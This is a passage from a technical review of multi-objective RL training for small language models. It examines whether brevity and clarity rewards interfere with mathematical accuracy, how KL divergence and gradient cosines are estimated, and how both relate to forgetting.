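Other experiments found a similar early gain from rewarding format alone. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a reward that checks the format of an answer but ignores whether it is correct. For about 15 steps accuracy rose as fast as with a correctness reward, and this early phase accounted for roughly 85% of the total improvement. The format-only run then levelled off, ending at 72.6% on MATH-500, compared with 74.6% for the correctness reward and 50.8% before training. *Reinforcement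 Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also reports that, for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, rewarding any readable final answer improved scores significantly, but rewarding correct answers improved them more.

How much a model can gain this way depends on where it starts. In Xin and colleagues' experiments, the format reward raised Mathstral-7B only from 51.4% to 52.0% on MATH-500, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%. Lyu compared several pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning. At both stages, 96% to 97% of the MATH-500 and GSM8K outputs with a readable answer had a box, so format explained almost none of the gain. The shared box is therefore a good explanation for the early agreement between accuracy and clarity on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, but may matter much less for a model that already boxes its answers.

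It doesn't explain the later fall in the clarity-only runs. A final clarity score of 0.948 means that about 95% of responses contained a box, yet only 13% were correct. The responses averaged 1,020 tokens, so nearly all reached the cap. Because only the last box counts, a model that solves the problem, keeps writing and then boxes something else gets no credit. The reasoning may also have deteriorated, since nothing in the reward depended on it. Telling these explanations apart would require reading the responses.

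Results from Qwen models also call for caution because their accuracy can rise even under random rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, against 29.1 points for correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on the Qwen model and a Llama model and found a similar contrast. It attributes much of the apparent gain to the Qwen model adapting to the prompt template and recalling problems it had already seen. So a rise in accuracy under another reward does not by itself show that the two objectives are related. In the brevity-only runs, which serve as a rough control, accuracy peaked at only 0.15, so not just any reward would have produced the larger gain seen with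 the clarity reward.

### A lower peak and a larger fall

Accuracy ended at 0.535 when the model trained on accuracy alone and at 0.359 when it trained on all three rewards. The gap of 0.176 is more than three times the larger of the two standard deviations across seeds (0.050, for the joint runs), so chance is unlikely to explain it, even with three seeds per condition.

About half of the gap comes from the joint runs' lower peak accuracy, which averaged 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the accuracy-only runs. The other half comes from the joint runs losing more accuracy after their peak, 0.141 compared with 0.059. In one pair of runs for which Lu and Jiang give the timing, both models had an accuracy of 0.44 at step 25. The joint run peaked at 0.52 at step 50, while the accuracy-only run reached 0.61 at step 165.

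Some of that loss comes from how it is measured. The peak is the highest of about sixty noisy scores on 100 problems, so it would exceed the average of the last five tests even if the model had stopped changing. Overfitting could also contribute, because each run went through its 300 training problems more than thirty times. Both effects apply whichever rewards a run used, so the difference between the two losses, 0.082, is a better estimate of the harm than the full 0.141.

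The single-reward runs are useful mainly because they show how much of the fall was due to the other rewards, and that accuracy could have climbed higher without them. The joint runs alone could not have shown either.

These experiments don't show which of the other rewards lowered accuracy. Brevity is the more likely cause, because the joint runs shortened responses to 113 tokens, less than a quarter of the length that the accuracy-only runs settled on. But training on the clarity reward alone also lowered accuracy. Training on accuracy with clarity, and on accuracy with brevity, would separate the two effects. The accuracy reward had only a third of the total weight in the joint runs, which could have slowed learning but would not explain why accuracy started to fall while the accuracy-only run was still improving.

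A length reward need not hurt accuracy. Xin and colleagues combined their format reward with a length reward that was highest at half the 3,072-token limit. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 56.8% across three problem sets, compared with 53.0% when trained with a correctness reward. When they moved the target to a tenth of the limit, responses kept getting shorter, and performance declined after an initial spike. This suggests that the problem in Lu and Jiang's experiments comes less from rewarding length than from a target that falls whenever the model reaches it.

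### When a fall counts as interference

Lu and Jiang count an objective as suffering interference if its test score falls from its peak and at least one other objective improves after that peak. The fall must exceed both 15% of the range that the score covered during the run and a noise floor, so an objective that only levels off does not count. The noise floor is the median absolute deviation of the changes from one test to the next, which measures how much the score normally fluctuates.

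The threshold is 15% because that falls in a gap between the two groups of runs. The accuracy-only runs lost at most 11% of their accuracy range after the peak, while the joint runs lost between 23% and 45%. This is a sensible way to set a threshold, but the data come from only one model, one problem set and three control runs.

The threshold is also relative to the range of accuracy, so a much smaller fall meets it on a model whose accuracy barely changes. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, the range is about 0.5, and the threshold is 15% of that, or seven or eight of the 100 test problems. One run on Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT met the definition with a fall of 0.04, although clarity and response length hardly changed, and Lu and Jiang call that case nominal.

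More importantly, the definition compares the final score with the peak of the same run. The joint runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base count as interference even though accuracy ended 0.34 above its starting value. A developer could save the model at its peak, but would then give up the later improvements in the other objectives. If other rewards keep an objective from ever rising as high as it would alone, the definition leaves out that loss, which was about half of the damage in the comparison above.

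### How far it extends across models

Lu and Jiang applied the definition to 30 REINFORCE runs on MATH-500, in which they tried ten ways of combining the three rewards on each of three small models. Interference occurred in 19 runs, and accuracy was the objective that suffered every time. Eighteen of the 19 runs were on the two Qwen2.5 models. With GRPO they count 21 of 30 runs, all but one of them on the Qwen2.5 models. (Their breakdown by model adds up to 20.)

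These totals are weaker evidence than they appear, because the ten runs on each model share that model's weaknesses, and one of the Qwen2.5 models is an instruction-tuned version of the other. The evidence is therefore closer to three observations than to thirty. It still shows that interference occurs with more than one way of combining rewards and more than one training algorithm.

The results on Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT are the clearest sign of real harm. This model could already finish many solutions and box the answer before training, so there was no large formatting gain to hide a loss in mathematical ability. Under nine of the ten methods, accuracy rose from 0.48 to between 0.53 and 0.58 within 200 steps, then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46, below its starting level. Responses shortened from 530 tokens to between 90 and 340.

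The third model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, is harder to classify. In February, the first version of the paper presented it as a model that can improve on all objectives at once. The current version reports one exception under REINFORCE, the equal-weight sum, where accuracy fell by 0.20 from its peak as responses shrank to about 210 tokens. Under GRPO, equal weights caused no interference on this model. Each result comes from a single run, so the difference could be due to the algorithm or to chance.

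Larger models show the same split. Qwen3-8B-Base improved on every objective. Its accuracy rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of mathematics problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on another, while its responses shortened from about 1,900 tokens to 650. Four other models ended with high clarity and responses of about 100 tokens but lost accuracy. Ministral-8B-IFT dropped from 0.74 to 0.51, Llama3.1-8B-IFT from 0.50 to 0.38, and DeepSeek-7B-Chat from 0.23 to 0.19. Qwen2.5-7B-Base fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51.

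Lu and colleagues noticed that shorter responses came with lower accuracy on the Ministral and Llama models. They suspected that pretraining had left these models with little room to improve, or that the models lacked the capacity to learn some of the objectives. Size alone can't explain the interference, since Qwen3-1.7B-Base avoided it under most methods and several models more than four times as large did not. Response length may also matter. Qwen3-8B-Base was still writing 650-token responses when its runs ended, while Qwen3-1.7B-Base showed interference in the one REINFORCE run that cut its responses to about 210 tokens. The Qwen3 models might face the same conflict as the others but take longer to reach it.

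The reward weights seem to matter little for Qwen3-8B within the range tested. When Lu and colleagues lowered the weight on accuracy from 0.5 to 0.25 under GRPO, accuracy stayed at 0.83 or 0.84, though these figures are averages over the checkpoints with the best trade-offs and would not show a late decline. Even when all the objectives improve together, the other rewards may still limit accuracy. Accuracy on Qwen3-8B-Base might have risen above 0.80 without them, and only a matched run trained on accuracy alone could show whether it would have.

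How far accuracy falls varies widely between seeds. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base three times with equal weights. The peaks were nearly identical (0.663, standard deviation 0.006), but average accuracy was 0.307 (standard deviation 0.171) by step 210 and 0.299 (standard deviation 0.212) by the end. The initial rise is therefore easy to reproduce, but a single curve is weak evidence of how far accuracy will fall afterwards, and most of the training curves in the paper are single runs. In the earlier paper, Lu and colleagues also saw identical REINFORCE runs learn at very different speeds. They repeated each of these runs three times and reported the fastest, so that paper is weaker evidence of how often training goes wrong.

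### Other tasks and their rewards

The single-reward controls cover only MATH-500, but Lu and Jiang also ran joint training on other kinds of task. The next table gives results with equal weights, one run per row. The final score is again an average over the last five tests.

| Dataset | Model | Score | Start | Peak | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base | Accuracy | 0.080 | 0.900 | 0.848 |
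| MBPP (short programs) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT | Pass rate | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.424 |
| XSum (news summaries) | Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT | Coverage | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.054 |

GSM8K is the most informative of these, because the model and the three rewards are the same as in the MATH-500 comparison. Accuracy fell by only about 6% of its range after its peak, so this run does not count as interference. Interference therefore depends on the problems as well as on the model. School problems have shorter solutions than competition problems, and shortening them further may reduce accuracy less.

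On MBPP the model trained on only two rewards, one for programs that pass their tests and one for brevity. The programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19, and the pass rate fell from the first evaluation onwards. This run is the closest to the missing experiment with accuracy and brevity alone, and it suggests that the brevity reward caused the decline. A run trained on the pass rate alone would be needed to tell how much of the decline would have happened without the brevity reward.

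Some of the other conflicts follow directly from the rules. For XSum, coverage is the share of the reference summary that the model's summary reproduces, and faithfulness is the share of the model's summary that appears in the reference. A summary of a few well-chosen words can therefore score high on faithfulness but not on coverage. During training, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and faithfulness rose from 0.155 to 0.794 while coverage collapsed. This is unsurprising, since two of the three rewards favoured short summaries. The rise is also weak evidence of faithfulness in the ordinary sense, because a four-token fragment can match the reference without summarizing the article.

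The rewards for IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, contain a similar conflict. The "helpfulness" reward is a word count that reaches its maximum at 150 words, so it discourages brevity. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-IFT, instruction following rose by 0.19 and helpfulness fell by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three seeds. Because this helpfulness reward measures length, the small decline is weak evidence that the responses became less useful. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, there was no interference, but the harmlessness score started at 0.999. The classifier behind that score detects toxic language, not compliance with dangerous requests, so it could have missed a real loss of safety.

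## KL divergence: how far apart the trained policies move

Lu and colleagues base their claim that brevity is orthogonal to accuracy and clarity on the distances between the trained policies rather than on test scores, which show how performance on each objective changed.

### The pairwise experiment

Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with GRPO under five weightings of the rewards. One run rewarded only accuracy, one only clarity and one only brevity. The other two used all three rewards, with a weight of 0.5 on accuracy in one run and 0.25 in the other. They plotted the KL divergence between each pair of models over training.

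The accuracy-only and clarity-only models stayed close to each other throughout, while the brevity-only model moved steadily away from both. Lu and colleagues concluded that accuracy and clarity strongly reinforce each other and "induce similar parameter updates", and that brevity pushes the updates in a fundamentally different direction, which they call orthogonal.

These distances do not determine the directions in which the policies moved. Two walkers who start together and end up five kilometres apart may have set off at right angles, in opposite directions, or along the same road at different speeds. Telling these cases apart also requires each walker's distance from the starting point. For the policies, that is each run's divergence from the starting model, which Lu and colleagues do not report.

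KL divergence compares only the models' outputs, so it is also doubtful evidence of how their parameters changed. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, used reinforcement learning to train a small model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding. The cosines between the weight changes were only about 0.00001, yet training on mathematics raised the science score by 7.6 points. Nearly orthogonal weight changes may therefore be normal even for tasks that help each other.

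### From distances to an angle

The law of cosines gives an angle of a triangle from the lengths of its three sides. KL divergence has a similar law, because it behaves like half a squared distance when policies are close together. Lu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from standard information geometry in a few lines.

Suppose that training on reward $r_i$ turns the reference policy into

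$$\pi_i(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}}{Z_i}.$$

Many idealized steps of the covariance law produce this policy if their sizes add up to $1/\beta$, so a large $\beta$ means that training has not gone far. For two policies of this form,

$$\log\frac{\pi_i(y)}{\pi_j(y)}=\frac{r_i(y)-r_j(y)}{\beta}-\log\frac{Z_i}{Z_j}.$$

Averaging this over responses from $\pi_i$ gives $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_j)$. When the rewards are small compared with $\beta$, $\log Z_i$ is about $\bar r_i/\beta+\mathrm{Var}(r_i)/2\beta^2$, and the average of $r_i-r_j$ under $\pi_i$ exceeds its average under the reference by about $\mathrm{Cov}(r_i-r_j,\,r_i)/\beta$. Putting these in, the mean rewards cancel and leave

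$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_i)}{2\beta^2},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_j)\approx\frac{\mathrm{Var}(r_i-r_j)}{2\beta^2},$$

with variances taken over the reference policy's responses. The variance of a difference is $\mathrm{Var}(r_i)+\mathrm{Var}(r_j)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_i,r_j)$, so

$$\cos\approx\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_j)}{2\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_j\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}}.$$

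This cosine is the correlation between the two rewards, so its sign matches the prediction of Lu and Jiang's covariance law.

If two policies with divergences of 0.02 and 0.05 from the reference moved in the same direction, the divergence between them is about 0.007. If they moved at right angles, it is 0.07, the sum of their divergences from the reference. If they moved in opposite directions, it is about 0.133.

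The formula is reliable only when training moves the policies a short way from the reference. Policy A from the earlier four-response example has a correlation of −0.41 between accuracy and brevity. Training it on each reward separately with $\beta=2.5$ and applying the formula to the exact divergences gives a cosine of −0.39, close to the correlation. With $\beta=0.25$, the divergences from the reference are 0.60 and 0.78, and the divergence between the two trained policies is 2.89. The formula then gives −1.09, which is below the minimum possible cosine of −1.

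An exact version works at any distance. *Model Doubt, Risk Aversion, and the Threshold for Trading* (2026), a paper on asset pricing, states it for any three distributions that give positive probability to the same outcomes and have finite divergences. Applied to policies, it reads

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_j)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}[\ell_j]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\ell_j],\qquad \ell_j=\log\frac{\pi_j}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}.$$

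The right side is positive if training on reward $i$ shifted probability towards the responses that training on reward $j$ also favoured. If $\pi_j$ has the exponential form above, the right side equals the change in the average of reward $j$ caused by training on reward $i$, divided by $\beta$. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves this case and notes that $\pi_i$ can then be any policy at all. In the example with $\beta=0.25$, training on accuracy lowers the share of short responses from 0.40 to 0.207, and the left side is $0.603+1.511-2.885=-0.77$, which is four times that change. So the sign is still meaningful when the cosine is not. (The reference comes second in one divergence and first in the other, and swapping the order breaks the identity.)

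### Why the pairwise divergences leave the angle open

The next table uses the small-move formula. It fixes the KL divergence between an accuracy-only policy and a brevity-only policy at 0.07, and the KL divergence of the accuracy-only policy from the reference at 0.02.

| Brevity-only policy's divergence from the reference | Direction relative to the accuracy-only policy |
|---|---|
| 0.165 | Same |
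| 0.050 | Orthogonal |
| 0.015 | Opposite |

A pairwise divergence of 0.07 can occur whether the two policies move in the same direction, in orthogonal directions or in opposite directions. The divergence can also rise steadily while both policies move in the same direction, if one moves faster. The growing distance of the brevity-only model is therefore weak evidence of orthogonality or conflict.

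Small pairwise divergences are just as ambiguous. Two policies that moved 0.002 and 0.003 from the reference in exactly opposite directions are only about 0.01 apart, while two that moved 0.20 and 0.25 in the same direction are 0.003 apart. Both pairs would look close on a plot with a scale large enough for the brevity-only model. Lu and colleagues report that the clarity-only model reached its best clarity only after step 240, so it did keep learning. But a model can raise its clarity score considerably by adding a box and a few list markers, which need not change its policy much.

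The runs on mixed rewards do not supply the missing information. In the idealized model, each run multiplies the reference probabilities by an exponential of its weighted reward, and each run's weights sum to 1. All five policies therefore lie in the plane through the three single-reward policies. Distances between points in a plane do not determine the position of a reference outside it, so even perfect measurements of all ten distances between these policies could not recover the angles at the reference.

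#### A target that keeps moving

The brevity reward could make its policy drift from the reference regardless of the direction in which it pushes. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that among all policies with a perfect score on a 0/1 reward, the one closest to the reference is the reference restricted to rewarded responses. Its divergence from the reference is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability that the reference policy earns the reward. On a problem that the model already solves 60% of the time, perfect accuracy can therefore require a divergence of as little as 0.51 nats per response. Once all eight rollouts for a problem are correct, their advantages are zero and the accuracy reward stops changing the policy there.

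The brevity reward has no such endpoint, because its target length keeps falling. If a policy starts at the reference and keeps only the shorter half of its responses, it moves $\ln 2\approx0.69$ nats away. The target then falls, and if the policy drops the longer half again, the divergence reaches 1.39 nats. After ten rounds it is 6.9 nats. The real target is an average over past rollouts and falls more slowly, but the divergence follows the same pattern. A moving target would therefore produce a steady rise in divergence even if shortening responses had no effect on accuracy or clarity.

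Lu and colleagues' brevity-only model produced its shortest responses at about step 165. Any later increase in divergence would need another explanation, such as random drift.

#### The missing controls

The most useful addition would be each run's divergence from the starting model at every step. This would also take little extra work. Lu and colleagues list a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 among their GRPO settings, so their training program was probably already estimating this divergence.

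Repeat runs on the same reward with different random seeds would show how much divergence comes from chance. Suppose two accuracy-only runs each end up 0.05 from the reference and 0.03 from each other. Their cosine is 0.7, even though their objectives are identical. A cosine of 0.7 between accuracy and clarity would then be as high as anyone could expect, and only a clearly lower value would indicate that the two rewards move the model in different directions. Lu and colleagues report no such repeats for this experiment.

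Training a model with a reward for responses below a fixed length would separate the effect of brevity from the effect of the moving target. If that model stopped drifting once its responses were short enough, most of the distance in the original plots would have come from programming the reward with a moving target.

### Estimating the divergence

$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over responses sampled from $p$. Measuring the divergence of the brevity-only model from the accuracy-only model therefore requires sampling responses from the brevity-only model and computing the probability of each under both models. Averaging the same log-ratio over the accuracy-only model's responses gives the negative of the opposite divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$. The result also depends on the prompts, since two policies may agree on training problems and differ on everything else.

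Because the models' responses differ so much in length, the unit also matters. *Per-response* divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token, as *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) shows with the chain rule of probability. If all responses have the same length, dividing by the number of tokens gives the *per-token* value. If lengths vary, there are at least two ways to calculate a per-token value: dividing the average per-response divergence by the average length, or averaging within each response and then across responses. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) estimates KL with a GRPO formula that averages within each response first, which gives a two-token response as much weight as a 500-token one.

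An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose each model can write only a two-token guess or a 500-token solution, and the guess and the solution differ from the first token. The model trained only for brevity guesses 99.9% of the time, while the model trained only for accuracy guesses 1% of the time.

| Divergence (nats) | Per response | Divided by average length | Averaged within responses first |
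|---|---|---|---|
| KL(brevity‖accuracy) | 4.6 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| KL(accuracy‖brevity) | 6.8 | 0.014 | 0.047 |

The divergence per response is larger when the accuracy-only model is the first argument, but the divergence per token is about 50 to 130 times larger when the brevity-only model is. A model that shortens its responses can therefore appear to move away faster just because the difference is spread over fewer tokens.

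No one can compute these divergences exactly for real models, because the number of possible responses is infinite. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) compares several estimators. The simplest, plain Monte Carlo, samples responses from $p$ and averages $\log(p/q)$. Its estimates are correct on average but noisy, and they can be negative even though a true KL divergence never is.

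When two policies are close, estimates of the divergence between them are noisy relative to its size. In the small-move approximation, the variance of the log-ratio is twice the divergence. If the divergence is 0.02, the log-ratio varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.2, ten times the divergence itself. Averaging the log-ratio over 512 rollouts, the number in one of Lu and colleagues' training rounds, would give a standard error of about 0.009. If all three divergences in the earlier example (0.02, 0.05 and the pairwise value) had independent errors of 0.01, the cosine would have an error of about 0.27.

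Many training programs use a correction proposed by John Schulman, which adds $q/p-1$ to the log-ratio of each sampled response. The added term is zero on average and keeps every estimate from going negative. But it becomes very large when $q$ gives a sampled response much higher probability than $p$ does, and Amini and colleagues show that the variance can be unbounded. In the example of guesses and solutions, the brevity-only model writes a solution once in a thousand responses. An estimate of KL(brevity‖accuracy) from 512 responses would be about 3.6 with no solution in the sample and 5.5 with one. Plain Monte Carlo would give about 4.6 in both cases.

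*f-Trajectory Balance* (Fawkes and Hartford, 2026) discusses another estimator, half the average *squared* log-ratio. Its gradient is correct on average for samples from the current policy, so it is useful in training, but its value is biased. In the same example it would give 10.6 instead of 4.6.

Amini and colleagues recommend computing the exact divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at every position of each sampled response, then adding up the results. This takes no extra computation because the program already has the next-token probabilities. The estimate is correct on average and never noisier than plain Monte Carlo. It was much more stable than the alternatives in their tests on GPT-2, an older model that they fine-tuned to write positive film reviews.

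### How far a score can change

The divergence from the reference is more than a missing control. It limits how much any other score can have changed. In the small-move approximation, training on reward $i$ changes the average of reward $j$ by

$$\Delta_j\approx\cos\,\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{Var}(r_j)}.$$

The KL divergence limits how much the reward can change, and the cosine determines the direction of the change and how much of that limit it reaches. If a model solves half of its attempts at a problem and then moves 0.02 nats per response, its accuracy can rise or fall by at most about 0.10. Sabbaghi and colleagues derive the worst case, a cosine of −1, where a policy's reward falls as far as it can within a given KL limit.

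*TMS* (2026) proves that, however far the policy moves, a score between 0 and 1 changes by at most the average of $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ over the prompts. Pinsker's inequality, which the proof uses, gives a limit half as large, $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Even the tighter limit soon becomes useless. A divergence of 0.01 per token over a 200-token response adds up to 2 nats, which makes the limit 1 and so allows the score to fall from 1 to 0. The limit also holds only for the prompts used to measure the divergence.

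The same inequality can be used in reverse, to calculate the minimum divergence between two trained policies from the difference in their accuracies. Lu and Jiang's accuracy-only and clarity-only policies had final accuracies of 0.535 and 0.134, so they must have been at least 0.32 nats per response apart on the test problems. Spread over the clarity-only model's 1,020-token responses, that minimum is only 0.0003 nats per token. The policies may well have been much further apart, but as with the boxed answer, a per-token divergence that looks like zero on a plot can accompany a large difference in accuracy.

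### Distance from the reference as a predictor of lost abilities

Research on *forgetting*, the loss of abilities that a model had before fine-tuning, has tested whether KL divergence from the starting model predicts this loss. Forgetting usually affects abilities that the new training does not reward, while interference affects rewarded ones, but both can happen because a policy moves too far while improving on something else.

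Shenfeld and colleagues make the strongest case that KL divergence predicts how much accuracy a model loses on earlier tasks. They trained a small image classifier on two tasks, recognizing digits and recognizing clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Many different policies could solve this task because, for example, any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. The loss of accuracy on clothing followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model, for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates given answers. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation ($R^2=0.96$).

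Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergence on the *new* task, with the starting model written first. The opposite order predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93, but measures of how much the weights had changed reached at most 0.58. They also calculated which correct labels would keep the classifier closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the relation between divergence and forgetting is causal in this setting.

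The fit was weaker for language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy. They also say that nobody has yet found a mechanism that explains why a shift on the new task would damage old abilities.

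*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relation. Across two small models, three target tasks and three training methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, which corresponds to only about 27% of the variation. Some of its results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct contradict any simple rule:

| Training | Divergence from the starting model | Loss on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
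| Supervised, on the model's own correct answers to MMLU | 3.0 | 14.0% |
| GRPO on MMLU | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| GRPO on Countdown | 34.9 | 0.9% |

GRPO on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, moved the policy more than ten times as far as supervised training on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, yet hardly damaged the model. Some of the difference in divergence may come from response length, if the values are per response and the model writes much more for Countdown than for MMLU. But even on a single task, a smaller divergence can come with more forgetting. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on MMLU, imitating its own answers gave a smaller divergence than imitating another model's (39.3 compared with 48.4) but more forgetting (34.6% compared with 28.9%).

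*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) compared per-token divergence with forgetting on two datasets of new facts. Larger divergences came with more forgetting on one dataset, but the correlation was often negative on the other. Neither result is firm, because each combination of model and task had only six data points. Together with *Retaining by Doing*, though, they make it unlikely that a single curve relates divergence to forgetting for all kinds of training.

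KL divergence measured on the new task is at best an indirect sign of changes elsewhere. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that penalizing divergence from the starting model on pretraining-like text reduced forgetting more than continuing to train on the same text. For a developer worried about losing a particular ability, divergence on prompts that use that ability is therefore probably a better warning sign than divergence on the training problems.

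Sabbaghi and colleagues safety-trained a Mistral model and several Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, then fine-tuned them on GSM8K with many combinations of learning rate and training length. Safety and helpfulness scores from reward functions both fell as the per-token divergence from the safety-trained model grew. Helpfulness dropped sharply in all the models at about 0.3 nats per token, which suggests a rough threshold. Larger models lost less at a given divergence.

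A divergence of 0.3 nats per token is a warning sign of general damage. It is well beyond the range in which the law of cosines holds, since it adds up to 90 nats over a 300-token response. Accuracy can fall at much smaller divergences, with a minimum of 0.0003 nats per token in Lu and Jiang's runs. The threshold also comes from fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset. A brevity reward could reach it earlier or later than a correctness reward, because it changes the number of tokens over which the divergence is averaged.

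## Gradient alignment measured during training

Gradients show which way each reward pushes a model, which the distance between two trained policies does not. At any point in a joint run, a training program can compute each reward's gradient separately and measure the cosine between them. Lu and Jiang did this on three models and found hardly any conflict between the objectives, although accuracy fell from its peak in most of their runs. Either the cosines were misleading or something other than opposed gradients lowered accuracy, and there are good reasons to suspect both.

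### One batch, one gradient per objective

The program samples one set of rollouts from the current policy, as in ordinary training. Every reward function scores every rollout, so each rollout gets a separate advantage for each objective. Ordinary training would merge these into one advantage and run one *backward pass*, the computation that finds the derivative of the training objective with respect to every parameter. To compare objectives, the program runs a backward pass for each of them on the same rollouts. With $N$ rollouts, the gradient estimate for objective $i$ is

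$$\hat g_i=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_i(y_k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x_k).$$

Each $\hat g_i$ has one entry per parameter. Multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding up the products gives their inner product, and doing the same with one gradient and itself gives its squared norm. The cosine is then

$$\cos(\hat g_1,\hat g_2)=\frac{\langle\hat g_1,\hat g_2\rangle}{\|\hat g_1\|\,\|\hat g_2\|}.$$

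*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows this procedure at every update because its training method adjusts the gradients according to the cosine. Two objectives require only three numbers, two squared norms and one inner product, and each processor can add up the terms for its own share of the parameters. Comparing the gradients therefore takes little compute, but obtaining them takes considerable time and memory. For a model with 4 billion parameters, one gradient takes 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per entry. Lu and colleagues report that, on the same hardware, their runs averaged 24 hours with separate gradients and 14 hours without them, though the two kinds of run also differed in other settings.

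Multiplying a whole gradient by a constant leaves the cosine unchanged, but dividing the advantages for each prompt by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, can change it because it changes how much each prompt counts. The cosine also uses the ordinary inner product, which weights responses differently from the Fisher metric, so its sign may differ from that of the reward covariance.

The cosine leaves out the lengths of the gradients, which matter for whether an objective falls. A small plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the weighted sum changes objective 1 by

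$$\eta\,\|g_1\|\,\big(w_1\|g_1\|+w_2\|g_2\|\cos(g_1,g_2)\big).$$

If the weighted gradient for brevity is five times as long as the one for accuracy, accuracy falls once the cosine between them drops below −0.2. If the two gradients are equally long, neither objective falls at any cosine above −1.

The convention of calling any negative cosine a conflict comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks. PCGrad, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2020, checks the sign of the inner product between two tasks' gradients. If it is negative, PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, for example replacing $g_1$ with

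$$g_1-\frac{\langle g_1,g_2\rangle}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2 .$$

The rule applies even when the plain sum would have improved both tasks, so "conflict" in this sense is a much weaker condition than harm.

### What the measurements found

Lu and Jiang found that the cosines in their joint runs drifted towards zero during training. They conclude that the objectives are "weakly coupled", neither strongly helping nor persistently opposing each other.

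Fang and colleagues found much stronger agreement between helpfulness and safety. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 100 steps on general instructions, using separate learned models to score helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared four versions of the update. The full method reduces the dominance of the longer gradient when the two agree and applies PCGrad's projection when they conflict. Two other versions each keep only one of these parts, and the last adds the gradients unchanged. The table gives the average cosine for each third of training and the share of updates with a negative cosine in the last third.

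| Update | Steps 1–33 | Steps 34–66 | Steps 67–100 | Conflicts, steps 67–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.661 | 0.584 | 0.265 | 19.1% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.661 | 0.576 | 0.398 | 12.5% |
| Projection only | 0.690 | 0.616 | 0.522 | 0% |
| Plain sum | 0.692 | 0.619 | 0.523 | 0% |

No version had any conflicts in the first two thirds of training. The projection-only version had none throughout, so in practice it was the same algorithm as the plain sum. These two versions had nearly identical cosines, which suggests that chance has little effect on the averages.

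The two versions with late conflicts also earned the highest training rewards for both objectives. Over the last 20 steps, the full method averaged 1.52 for helpfulness and 2.01 for harmlessness, compared with 1.15 and 1.74 for the plain sum. A falling cosine therefore accompanied more progress. Late conflict may mean that the model has run out of changes that help both objectives. When no small step can improve both, and neither gradient is zero, the two gradients must point in exactly opposite directions.

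Fang and colleagues also trained the model to write correct and short solutions to mathematics problems, a pair of objectives much closer to Lu and Jiang's. They report no cosines for those runs.

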